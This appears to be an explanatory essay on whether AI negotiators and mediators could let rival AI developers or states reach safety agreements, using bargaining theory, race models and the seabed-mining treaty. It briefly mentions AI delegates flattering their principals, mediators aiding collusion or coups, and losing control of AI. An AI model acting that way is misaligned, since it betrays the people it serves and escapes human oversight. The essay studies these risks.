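# Could AI negotiation help avert an AI race by making safety agreements possible?

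## What AI negotiation is and which problems it is meant to solve

AI negotiation is the use of AI systems to prepare, conduct or mediate bargaining on behalf of people or institutions. Such a system might help a company settle a supply contract, or help a government work out what it wants from a treaty. Some researchers hope these systems could also help the companies and states that develop AI agree on a slower and safer course.

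Suppose two companies build the most capable AI models. The managers of both think the next generation could be dangerous and would like six more months to test it. Neither company waits, because if only one did, it would lose customers, staff and influence, and the other could still release a dangerous model. This pressure on rivals to develop AI faster, and with less care, than they would choose if the others slowed down too is called race dynamics.

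A safety agreement is an agreement between states or developers that lowers the risk from AI. For example, two rival companies could agree that neither will start a training run above a certain size until its previous model has passed a set of tests. They could let an outside body examine new models before release, or promise to report serious incidents within three days. Each could also promise that, once any model shows a specified dangerous ability, it will pause if the other does. All of these terms would burden the companies, but their managers might gladly accept them if they could count on the rival to do the same.

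### Why rivals miss deals that both would take

The usual explanation of what stops them comes from the study of war. War is destructive, so two governments that could foresee how a war would end should both prefer to agree to that outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fight anyway.

His example has two sides dividing $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. These splits form the bargaining range, the set of terms that every party prefers to no agreement. In general, if side A wins with probability p, and the costs of war to the two sides, as shares of the prize, are c_A and c_B, then A's share can lie anywhere between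 p − c_A and p + c_B. The width of the range is c_A + c_B, which equals the waste that a deal would save. This result assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that the prize can be split finely. If an AI race replaces the war in this example, much of the waste is the added chance of a disaster that would hit both rivals.

A deal usually exists, then. Fearon's first explanation for why the parties fail to reach it is private information, which is what one party knows about its strength, plans or limits and the others don't. If each side is certain it will win, war looks worth $80 to each, and no split of $100 gives both of them $80. Milder optimism narrows the range of deals both would accept. If A estimates its chance of winning at p and B estimates its own at r, a deal remains possible as long as p + r − 1 is smaller than c_A + c_B.

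Each side also has a reason to misstate what it knows, so the two cannot simply compare notes and arrive at a common estimate. If A lets its demands depend on how tough B claims to be, B does best to claim toughness whether or not it is tough, and A learns nothing from the claim. Fearon's example is July 1914, when the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A state can make itself believed by doing something it would be unlikely to do if it were bluffing, such as mobilising troops, but that step may itself bring war closer. The nearest equivalent in an AI race is perhaps a very large order of chips, which is also a step in the race.

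Sometimes a party hides its strength instead. Fearon points out that states rarely publish their war plans, since an enemy who knows them can fight better. An AI developer has much the same problem, because it could prove to a rival how far along its next model is by opening up its research, but that would give away what it was bargaining over.

Fearon's second explanation is the commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit everyone but at least one party would later gain by breaking it. No authority above states can force them to keep their promises. A rising state can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing binds it to that promise. Fearon argues that this, rather than the growth itself, tempts a declining neighbour to go to war early. AI raises a closely similar problem, because a developer that trains in secret during a joint pause might gain a lead that no later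 penalty could undo. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both explanations to states in the period before one of them builds a superintelligent system, and gives more weight to commitment than to private information.

The third explanation is that some goods are hard to divide, such as the throne of Spain, which only one prince can hold. Fearon finds this explanation the least convincing, since rivals can usually pay each other, link one issue to another, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families, he notes, have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) went further and argued that indivisible goods are really a commitment problem. Being first to a very powerful AI system does seem indivisible. Computing power, revenue and release dates are easier to divide, so a negotiator could bargain over those, provided that the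 winner would keep to the agreed shares afterwards.

All of this treats each side as a single, perfectly rational actor. Fearon deliberately sets aside cases in which analysts with the same facts reach different conclusions because the problem is too complicated for them. Real negotiators routinely face such problems, and the case for AI help is simplest there. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt observe that negotiations often miss the best outcome when time is short, when many parties take part, or when the parties cannot exchange information openly. For example, six developers form fifteen pairs, each with its own grievances, and a draft with only ten optional clauses allows 1,024 different packages, too many for a team of diplomats to go through with six sets of clients in a week.

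### Delegates and mediators

Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies how the world might get through the arrival of very powerful AI, has published the fullest description of how AI negotiation could work. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, which Cotton-Barratt and Vaintrob wrote with Oly Sourbut and Rose Hadshar in April 2026, presents a design with two roles. An AI delegate bargains for one party, and an AI mediator serves all parties and proposes terms to them.

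The delegate first reads the background documents and asks its principal (the person or institution it represents) about what it is least sure of. It uses the answers to build a model of what the principal wants, then works out how the bargaining is likely to go and picks a strategy. When something important comes up and it cannot confidently predict the principal's view, it asks. Finally, it returns with a proposal and an analysis of the trade-offs, including why it would be hard to get more. Its developers would train it to get results that are good by the principal's own standards.

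The mediator sits between the delegates. A trusted third party runs it or, when the stakes are higher, the parties rely on cryptographic security and code they can inspect. The mediator communicates with every party or its delegate, and can receive confidential information without passing it on. It searches for deals that all sides will like and proposes them to the delegates.

Invented numbers for the two companies show how this could work. The first would pause for six months in return for computing time worth at least $40 million, and the second would give up to $60 million worth. Neither wants to tell the other its limit, because the other could then hold out for a deal close to it. Both instead tell the mediator, which proposes $50 million without revealing either limit. This is meant to address Fearon's first obstacle by letting private facts shape the terms without being disclosed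 to the other side.

The companies still have a reason to misstate their limits, however. If the second company claims that its limit is $50 million, a mediator that splits the difference will propose $45 million, and the company will gain $5 million by lying. If the first company also lies and claims to need $55 million, the mediator will see no overlap and report that no deal exists. Forethought concedes that, because of known impossibility theorems, parties will sometimes do best by misleading the mediator, unless its designers are willing to give up many good deals. The designers would therefore look for a setup in which lying rarely helps, helps only a little, or helps in cases that a party finds hard to identify.

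Forethought acknowledges that high-stakes bargaining needs a kind of security that "isn't possible today", and that nobody knows how to make an AI delegate reliably serve its principal's deeper interests when flattering the principal is easier. It suggests practising first on small matters, such as office temperature.

A more basic gap is that neither role does much to ensure that the parties keep an agreement. Even if a mediator finds the deal with the six-month pause and the $50 million, the first company can still train in secret in month four. Forethought proposes a separate technology for this problem, an AI auditor that would examine one side's confidential records and report only its conclusions. The sketch orders six technologies roughly by how achievable they look now. Automated negotiation is second, and confidential monitoring is last even though it addresses what may be the most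 important obstacle in a race.

### Where the proposal came from

The idea has roots in cooperative AI, a field that studies how AI systems can handle cooperation problems. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Allan Dafoe, Edward Hughes, Yoram Bachrach and colleagues, sets out research questions for the field. The Cooperative AI Foundation argues in its course unit *AI for Human Cooperation* that many of humanity's greatest challenges are cooperation problems, so AI systems that are good at cooperation could be invaluable in solving them. This argument is about cooperation in general and does not depend on there being an AI race.

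In March 2025, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt explicitly connected negotiation to the race, claiming that automated negotiation could help AI companies and states find, and "commit to", alternatives to racing that all of them would prefer. Commitment would take more than negotiation tools. In the Forethought article, these tools relieve the shortage of time and attention and process private information confidentially, while separate verification and enforcement tools address the fear that someone will cheat. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt wanted a large shift of effort, and thought that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on helpful AI applications of this broad kind, including negotiation.

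In September 2025, 80,000 Hours took up the idea in a careers guide, *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, which it has since revised. The guide argues that AI tools could find mutually beneficial agreements that people would otherwise miss, perhaps by simulating thousands of hours of negotiation and trying out a vast number of agreements before proposing one. It cites Fearon on why wars happen. 80,000 Hours is more cautious than Forethought about how many people should work in the area, and would like to see a few hundred thoughtful people in it for now, since nobody yet knows which work will be useful. The guide acknowledges that it draws extensively on the Forethought article, so the two should not count as independent judgements.

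By April 2026 Forethought was making a stronger claim, that the benefits of better coordination might be "close to necessary" for getting through the transition to more powerful AI safely. But it no longer wanted to speed up all coordination tools, so it put "defense-favoured" in the paper's title. A confidential mediator, for example, could help AI companies collude against everyone else or help a small group plan a coup. Forethought thinks some versions of the technology are worth speeding up but says it is not yet confident which.

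### The argument about timing

The reason to speed up work on AI negotiation, rather than wait for better models that will presumably be better negotiators, is timing. If AI advances quickly, a few months can separate a manageable system from a dangerous one, and a tool that helps rivals agree on limits is far more useful before that point than after it. 80,000 Hours calls the general strategy differential technology development, which means influencing the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come first. It gives the example of verification, where getting sophisticated tools a few months earlier could let developers settle critical safety commitments before the dangerous systems exist.

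The argument also depends on there being a delay between when a technology becomes possible and when it is put to use, and on people being able to shorten it. 80,000 Hours offers the COVID-19 vaccines as a precedent. Scientists had proven the underlying mRNA technology by the mid-2000s, yet the vaccines arrived only in late 2020, almost a year into the pandemic. Forethought suggests that developers could shorten the delay for AI tools by collecting specialised training data, writing benchmarks that score negotiating performance, building software around existing models, and persuading AI companies to set aside computing power for these uses.

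In *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, finm (2026) points out that some bargains work only while the parties are uncertain about the future, which is another reason to negotiate early. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy before lightning strikes the house, but not afterwards. Similarly, two rivals who each might win a race have a reason to insure each other against losing it. Once one of them is clearly ahead, the leader no longer has that reason.

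Forethought adds that anyone can start building a helpful tool without permission, whereas slowing down a dangerous one usually takes broad agreement. This is true of building an AI mediator, but both rivals must agree to use it before it can help. Forethought also expects diplomats to adopt such tools more slowly than businesses, so delays in government could easily cancel out the months a developer saves.

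One objection to charitable work on these tools is that the market will build them anyway, because businesses negotiate constantly and will pay for help. In Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that market forces may far outweigh a charitable project, that the project may merely displace work a company would have done, or that automation may soon make the work trivially easy to repeat. They reply that the market can take a year or two to adjust, that a short lead still matters if it falls at a crucial time, and that funders can pick applications for which few customers will pay. 80,000 Hours worries that if people simply wait, good tools may arrive only after AI has matched human abilities.

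The strength of the reply depends on the tool. For an ordinary commercial delegate, I think the objection is mostly right, and Forethought agrees that the commercial incentives there are clear. The objection is much weaker for treaty talks between governments and for confidential monitoring, where the up-front costs are high and everybody benefits. Public funders have begun to support work on some related problems. The British research agency ARIA funded a project on negotiation and contract enforcement between AI agents that do not trust each other, which Marro describes in *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*.

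Others object that work on AI tools speeds up AI progress, which a safety agreement would slow. The Forethought appendices answer that negotiation tools are "peripheral to core AI progress". The tools might attract investment by adding to the excitement about AI, or they might draw talented people away from other AI work, but the net effect is probably very small either way. 80,000 Hours also thinks the added hype is insignificant compared with the billions already spent on building more capable systems.

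That seems right about the amount of money involved, but it does not address the skills involved. 80,000 Hours advises people to choose applications that do not contribute to dangerous capabilities, and considers fact-checking tools much safer to build than tools that rely on strategic planning or persuasion. A delegate that models its opponent and chooses a strategy to win the most for its principal is plainly one of the riskier tools. A mediator that searches for terms both sides can accept needs those skills less, so the reply works better for mediators than for delegates.

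## When racing rivals have a deal to make

A mediator can broker a deal only if some terms would suit both sides. In a race, that depends on how much each rival expects to gain by racing and how much danger it sees. The following example uses invented numbers. Two developers, A and B, are competing to build a very powerful AI system. Each values winning at 100, losing to a rival whose system turns out safe at 20, and a catastrophe at 0, whoever causes it.

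If both race, each has an even chance of winning, and their haste creates a 30% chance of catastrophe, so each can expect 0.7 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20) = 42. If both slow down, the odds stay even but the chance of catastrophe falls to 10%, so each can expect 0.9 × 60 = 54. Both would rather slow down together than race together.

But if B slows down and A races, A wins 80% of the time, with a 25% chance of catastrophe. That is worth 0.75 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20) = 63 to A and 27 to B. So A gains by racing whether B slows down (63 instead of 54) or races (42 instead of 27). The same is true for B, so both race and get 42 each, when they could have had 54. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by breaking the deal whatever the other does, though both would be better off if they both kept it.

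### How greater danger can make a deal easier

Now let the chance of catastrophe rise to 40% when one developer races and 45% when both do, and leave everything else alone.

| | Lower risks | Higher risks |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 54 each | 54 each |
| One races alone | 63 for the racer, 27 for the other | 50.4 for the racer, 21.6 for the other |
| Both race | 42 each | 33 each |

At the higher risks, A no longer gains by cheating on a rival that slows down, because A gets 50.4 by racing and 54 by slowing down too. But if A expects B to race, A will also race, since it gets 33 by racing and only 21.6 by slowing down. This is an assurance game, in which each side wants to keep the deal as long as it expects the other to keep it. A joint slowdown and a joint race are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each developer expects of the other.

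Credible reassurance can therefore be enough. If A thinks B will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 54p + 21.6(1 − p) to A, and racing is worth 50.4p + 33(1 − p). Slowing down is better once p exceeds 0.76. A needs this much confidence because it would lose 11.4 points by slowing down if B raced, but only 3.6 by racing if B slowed down. At the lower risks, no amount of reassurance would help, because if A were sure B would slow down, it would expect 63 from racing, 9 more than from slowing down too. Only a change in the payoffs would help, such as a reliable penalty of more than 9 points for racing alone.

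*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, calculates when the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game in a simpler case. If both sides pause, nobody builds the AI and both score zero. If only one side builds it, that side either wins or causes a catastrophe. When a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the race becomes an assurance game once the chance of catastrophe passes 50%. That threshold falls to 10% when a catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1% when it is 99 times as bad. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose to the rival, because a side that builds alone can't lose to its rival.

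One commenter replied that leaders might not weigh things this way, since a leader who hopes AI will defeat ageing could see winning as the difference between dying and living for a very long time. The post's author thought few government officials reason like this, but that heads of AI companies might.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe the same kind of game in *The Manhattan Trap*, calling it a trust dilemma. They assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first, which are the assumptions that might lead the United States to race. They argue that, under these same assumptions, a race raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI, and also undermines liberal democracy.

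*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most tasks of economic or military importance. The countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the perceived risk is greater, cooperation becomes more stable, though they may still accelerate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a similar analysis to dangers that accumulate, such as misuse and proliferation, which could also create conditions for cooperation. All of these results depend on assumptions about how leaders weigh a catastrophe, so their agreement is weak evidence about what real governments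 would do.

The rivals may disagree about the risks and so have different incentives. If A believes the lower estimates and B the higher ones, B will keep a deal as long as it is sure A will too, but A intends to cheat. Better terms would help little, but safety tests that A trusted would help more if they showed that B was right about the danger.

### When one side is ahead

So far the developers have been evenly matched. Suppose the risks are the lower ones again, but A is well ahead and would win 90% of the time if both raced. Racing is now worth 0.7 × (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20) = 64.4 to A and 19.6 to B. A slowdown that let B catch up and made the odds even would be worth 54 to each, so A would refuse it, even though B would much prefer it to racing.

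Both developers can still gain from a deal. If A wins with probability q after a joint slowdown, the slowdown is worth 18 + 72q to A and 90 − 72q to B. A prefers it to racing if q is above about 64%, and B prefers it if q is below about 98%. The values in between form a bargaining range like Fearon's. The slowdown raises the combined value to the two developers from 84 to 108, leaving 24 points to share. If A kept an 81% chance of winning, each developer would gain about 12.

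A negotiator would have to turn those odds into terms. If both developers simply promised to stop for six months, A might keep its lead, or B might use the time to copy A's methods. They could instead agree that A may resume earlier, that B may train only up to a certain size, or that A will give B computing time in return for a longer pause. Each of these terms would change q, by amounts that the two sides will estimate differently. An AI delegate or mediator might be good at searching through the combinations. But a q between 64% and 98% only means that both developers would prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race. Either might still do better by signing and then racing in secret.

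One kind of trade might partly enforce itself. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager analyse a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. Their precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that gave up nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear power. If the leader stops sharing, the laggard can go back to racing. That threat remains credible because the shared knowledge has kept the laggard from falling too far behind. A promise of regular payments is weaker, because a leader that has pulled far enough ahead can simply stop paying.

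When the prize for being first is large, this pact works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small. The leader won't bother to make a deal with a rival too far behind to threaten it, and a rival that is almost level has too good a chance of winning to stand aside.

### When knowing more about a rival is dangerous

To find a deal in that range, a negotiator needs to know how far ahead A is. But the best-known formal model of an AI race suggests that developers would not make everyone safer by simply publishing their progress.

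In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

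The authors compare three situations. The teams may know nobody's capability, including their own, or each may know only its own, or all may know everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | e = 1, μ = 2 | e = 1, μ = 4 | e = 0.5, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 8% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 42% |

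The case where everyone's capability is public shows how this happens. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake it, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team gives up once these are equal, at s = Δ/e. The size of the lead therefore limits how safe the leader can be without being overtaken. If it is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is at its maximum (e = 1), it takes a 70% risk of disaster, however capable it is.

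A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak. A weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. In a field with a wide spread of abilities, two weak teams are much less likely than two closely matched ones, so public knowledge is worse in the first two columns. In the third column, where the teams are less hostile and capability matters less, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues call their overall finding a "curse of too much information", but only a narrower result holds in every case of the model. Teams are safest when they don't know even their own capability, which no developer can arrange.

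The result also depends on the highest score always winning, but real research involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) therefore models a race between two states in which the lower score sometimes wins. State i wins with probability e^(mkᵢ) / (e^(mkᵢ) + e^(mkⱼ)), where kᵢ and kⱼ are the two scores and e is now the mathematical constant. The number m measures how strongly the scores determine the winner. At m = 0, each state has an even chance of winning, and as m grows, the model approaches Armstrong and colleagues' race.

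Public information is more dangerous than private information only when the race is highly decisive and the states are hostile enough. In one setting with high enmity, this happens once decisiveness (m) reaches about 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. Below that, cutting safety a little raises the chance of winning too little to justify the risk, so even close rivals become more careful once they know their relative positions. A state that learns it is far behind has even less reason to take the risk.

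Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev claimed, without offering proof, that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built quickly to catch up. By the time it learned of its mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Reliable figures might have prevented much of that build-up. Reliable information had the opposite effect when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, also in 1957. The launch publicly proved that the two countries were close, and the United States made its delayed satellite programme a top priority again.

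The missile and satellite cases fit the model well, but they were chosen as illustrations. The example of safe secrecy, South Africa's nuclear weapons programme, fits less well because South Africa had no rival of similar strength racing against it. So the cases make the mechanism plausible but don't show how often it operates.

In one account of the race to build the atomic bomb, estimates from 1939 and 1940 of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing their results. As the uncertainty shrank, the race became more decisive and governments took more risks. If AI follows the same path, developers can reveal their progress more safely while the route to very powerful systems is still unclear than once everyone knows the last steps.

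Neither model includes agreements, so neither is an argument against the inspections that an agreement might need. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave agreements to future work, but note that information could then help states make their own conduct depend on their rivals'. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. The danger is in revealing that the race is close before any deal is in place. Even a confidential mediator could do this by accident, since B could infer roughly how far behind it is from a proposal that leaves A with 81% odds.

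Han, Pereira and Lenaerts write in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* (2019) that openness about safety measures is plausibly good for everyone, while openness about capabilities could make the competition fiercer. Rivals could therefore start by sharing test methods and accident reports, and reveal how far their best models have come only under an agreed limit.

### When self-interest favours stopping

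*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that a disaster is never worse for a team than losing to a rival it regards with maximum enmity. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption and conclude that two rival superpowers could each have a selfish reason to support a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans in virtually every economically relevant field. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely.

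In their model, two states choose once between racing and pausing. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for both states, while a winner that paused has no such risk. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe is worth −C. At W = 1, the loser of a safe race gets nothing. Racing against a rival that pauses improves a state's odds of winning, and it improves them more when the technology is less uncertain.

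The result depends mostly on C, the harm of a catastrophe relative to the benefit of a safe win. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty about the technology (σ = 0.1), the paper's formulas give two thresholds. If C is below about 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, they are in an assurance game, where a joint pause is stable if each trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9, each state pauses even if its rival keeps racing, because the danger its own racing would add outweighs the benefit.

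Those thresholds change when one side is ahead. If the leader would win 90% of the time at equal effort, it will keep a joint pause however small C is, but the laggard will cheat unless C is above about 3.7. Roussel and colleagues let the leader keep its 90% odds during the pause, whereas in the earlier example the leader refused because the slowdown made the odds even. A deal that protects the lead satisfies the leader but gives the laggard more reason to cheat. The laggard might still hold back. In the strategic model of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

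Roussel and colleagues also make the pause look unusually attractive by assuming that one of the states still gets superintelligence afterward, with no risk at all, and keeps the full prize. If a 5% chance of catastrophe remained after a joint pause, and nothing else changed, the same calculation for two equal states would require C to be about 2.7 instead of 1.6. A moratorium that nobody expected to end would be a different game, since neither state could look forward to winning safely.

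Leaders might also think that racing is less dangerous than the 15% risk used in the model. Roussel and colleagues chose that figure by judgement, informed by surveys of AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. With a 5% risk, and the smaller gain in speed that goes with it in the model, the first threshold rises from 1.6 to 2.9. As evidence that leaders are becoming more worried, they cite opinion polls, open letters, the new government safety institutes, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. These show that concern about AI has spread, but a government can sign a declaration without being willing to give up a lead over its main rival.

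The other threat to the result is confidence that superintelligence is within reach. If the uncertainty halves, to σ = 0.05, the threshold for a joint pause rises from 1.6 to about 2.2, because a sprint is more likely to succeed. So progress that makes the danger easier to see can also make cheating more tempting. The authors suggest several extensions that could change their result, including more than two players, moves over time instead of a single choice, and domestic politics. For example, an American president faces an election every four years and might reject a pause that would benefit the country over twenty years.

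Some governments may care mainly about staying ahead. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models each state's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The formula leaves out catastrophe, so a state that slows down alone for safety only loses ground, and both states cut safety to the minimum. A negotiator could offer such states equal limits that leave the balance between them unchanged, but could not persuade them by showing how dangerous the race has become.

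### A race in which the danger cancels out

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of catastrophe may fail to slow a race even when both sides take it seriously. In his model, the first developer to deploy AGI takes the prize, but a failure hurts both equally. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the prize is worth 20, deployment costs 6, the AI has a 60% chance of being safe, and each side loses 100 in a catastrophe. Deploying first is worth 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 100 − 6 = −34, and letting the rival deploy first is worth −0.4 × 100 = −40. Each side would rather go first, although it expects a loss either way. If each side loses 200 in a catastrophe instead, the figures become −74 and −80, and going first is still better by 6, because the larger loss lowers both figures equally.

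The calculation assumes that if one side waits, the other will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway. Tan defends this assumption by saying that he is describing a race already under way, in which a rival's acceleration is the default. He says Abraham and colleagues describe the moment before a race begins, when both sides can still choose. But if both developers held back, each would get 0, which is much better than −34, so a developer that was sure its rival would wait would wait too. In these conditions the rivals are in an assurance game, and they keep racing because each expects the other not to stop. An agreement that changed this expectation could work even late in a race.

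Tan also shows how a developer's confidence in its own safety can strengthen the incentive to race. If A thinks its AI has a 70% chance of being safe and B's has only 60%, A sees an additional gain of 0.1 × 100 = 10 in going first. This gain grows with the severity of the catastrophe, so the developers most afraid of disaster may have the strongest reason to hurry. If B thinks the same about its own AI, at least one of them is wrong. A mediator could correct the mistake by letting both compare their safety tests privately, if both accepted the tests as fair.

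Tan recommends making developers liable for the harm they cause, and sharing the prize. In the example, if the loser gets nothing, each side wants to deploy first once the prize is worth more than 10. If the loser gets 40% of the prize, that threshold rises to 50, and with an equal split neither side gains anything by going first. A negotiator could therefore slow the race by settling in advance how the rivals would divide the benefits of AGI. But Tan also expects the winner to gain a decisive military and economic advantage. The loser would then have no way to collect its share, so the promise to share would have to bind the winner before anyone knew who it was.

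## Computer models in two treaty negotiations: seabed mining and acid rain

States have tried before to divide a prize without knowing who would win it. In the 1970s more than 150 of them bargained over the metals on the deep ocean floor, which no company had yet mined commercially. A computer model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) helped them settle what future mining companies would pay. In the early 1990s European governments used another model, RAINS, when they decided how far each country should cut the sulphur pollution that causes acid rain. Both models helped rivals agree on the facts and find packages that suited several parties. Although neither was an AI system, this is part of the job that researchers now want to give an AI mediator.

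### Pricing an industry that did not exist

The seabed negotiations were about mining polymetallic nodules, small lumps of manganese and iron oxides that in one part of the Pacific are also rich in nickel, copper and cobalt. The United Nations had declared such resources the "common heritage of mankind" without settling what that meant. The developing countries, bargaining together as the Group of 77, would accept the rest of a new Law of the Sea convention, which also covered navigation and fishing, only if there was a deal on the nodules. The International Seabed Authority (2022), which the convention set up to manage the nodules, writes that no part of the convention was harder to negotiate.

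Payments were an especially stubborn problem, as Lance Antrim, who helped build the MIT model, describes in a chapter of Nyhart (1985), *Coastal Zone and Continental Shelf Conflict Resolution*. Developing countries expected mining to be very profitable and wanted companies to pay a lot, while industrialised countries expected thin profits and wanted companies to pay little. By early 1978 the delegates knew a good deal about mining but had no way to compare proposals, and each camp kept backing extreme ones. The dispute resembles the clash of estimates in Fearon's account of war, but much of the disagreement here came from ignorance rather than secrecy, since nobody had ever run a seabed mine.

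The model grew out of a course in law and engineering. At first its developers did the calculations by hand, which took over a day for each case. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) then paid MIT to expand the model and put it on a computer. *Deep Ocean Mineral Mining* (Doelling, 1978) describes how it worked. A user entered almost 200 values, such as the depth of the water, the distance to port and the price of nickel. The program used these to calculate which pumps, pipes and ships the mine would need, then the costs, taxes and income for each year. Its main result was the internal rate of return, the discount rate at which a project's future income is worth what the project costs.

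In the baseline case, a company collects three million tons of nodules a year. It spends about $560 million before its first sale, then roughly $100 million a year against revenue of $258 million, and earns a return of 18.14%. If the price of nickel is 25% lower, the return falls by 5.4 percentage points. A two-year delay between investing and starting work reduces the return to 12.95%. Delegates who disagreed about profits could trace their disagreement to a particular input and see how much that input changed the return.

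### Why suspicious delegations accepted the model

The developing countries had good reason to be wary. The US government had paid for the model in order to plan its own regulation of mining companies, and former members of the MIT team had joined the US delegation.

Several things helped overcome this. The team had developed more than 75% of its cost estimates independently of the four big mining consortia, often by scaling the known costs of offshore oil equipment. Banks, engineers and the consortia had reviewed drafts. MIT published the assumptions in full, and any delegation could ask the team to change them or test one of the delegation's own proposals.

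A group of church organisations also arranged a Saturday workshop away from UN grounds, so that nobody would seem to have approved the model in advance. The European mining industry criticised the model there, which Antrim thinks was partly out of concern about an independent source of figures. The criticism and MIT's replies helped convince developing countries that the model was not biased against them. Jens Evensen of Norway, whom those countries respected, then asked for a test of his own proposal and said he would use the results to revise it.

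Tommy Koh of Singapore, who chaired the group negotiating the payments, had his experts test scores of possible compromises on a version of the model that ran on an Apple II. The US delegation agreed beforehand that only Koh's group would see the results. This was close to Forethought's confidential mediator, except that the secrecy depended on a promise by people who worked for one of the parties.

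Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the main committee on the seabed, objected to this in 1978, complaining that experts arguing over "fictitious data" had turned the delegates into "mere spectators". The same complaint would apply to an AI mediator whose proposals the negotiators could not check for themselves.

### The bargain that the model helped to find

The developing countries cared about the total that a mine would pay over its life, whenever the money arrived. The mining countries cared more about a company's income in the early years. For a company that discounts future money at 15% a year, paying $100 million after one year costs $87 million in today's money, while paying $300 million after twenty years costs only $18 million. So larger but later payments could please both sides.

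Their different forecasts also left room for a deal. If payments rise steeply with profits, a government that expects rich mines can expect to collect a lot, while a company that expects poor ones can expect to pay little. In 1979 the US delegation used the model to run 14 scenarios of an earlier draft, and found that the draft put a relatively heavier burden on barely profitable mines than on highly profitable ones. Norway's next proposal moved the burden towards the more profitable mines.

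Koh's final compromise combined a $500,000 application fee, a minimum payment of $1 million a year, a royalty on sales and a share of profits. The royalty began at 2% and doubled once a company had recovered its investment with interest. The profit share ran from 35% to 50% before that point and from 40% to 70% after it, with the highest rates on the highest profits.

These rates were less severe than they sound because they applied only to profit from mining, not from transport or metal processing. The terms set mining's share of profit equal to its share of total costs, with a minimum of 25%. The minimum also limited how much profit a company could shift on paper to its refinery. In MIT's baseline, mining made up only about a fifth of the costs, so the minimum would have applied, and a 70% rate would have taken 17.5% of the total profit.

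MIT tested the compromise on six scenarios, from a weak mine to a very profitable one:

| Return before payments | Return after payments | Total paid to the Authority |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0% | 6.1% | $258 million |
| 9.8% | 8.6% | $429 million |
| 15.4% | 13.8% | $574 million |
| 21.7% | 19.5% | $1,015 million |
| 22.3% | 20.2% | $1,792 million |
| 26.6% | 23.9% | $1,964 million |

The best mine pays more than seven times as much as the worst but keeps most of its return. A negotiator could hardly have designed such terms by trading one royalty rate against another.

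### What became of the seabed deal

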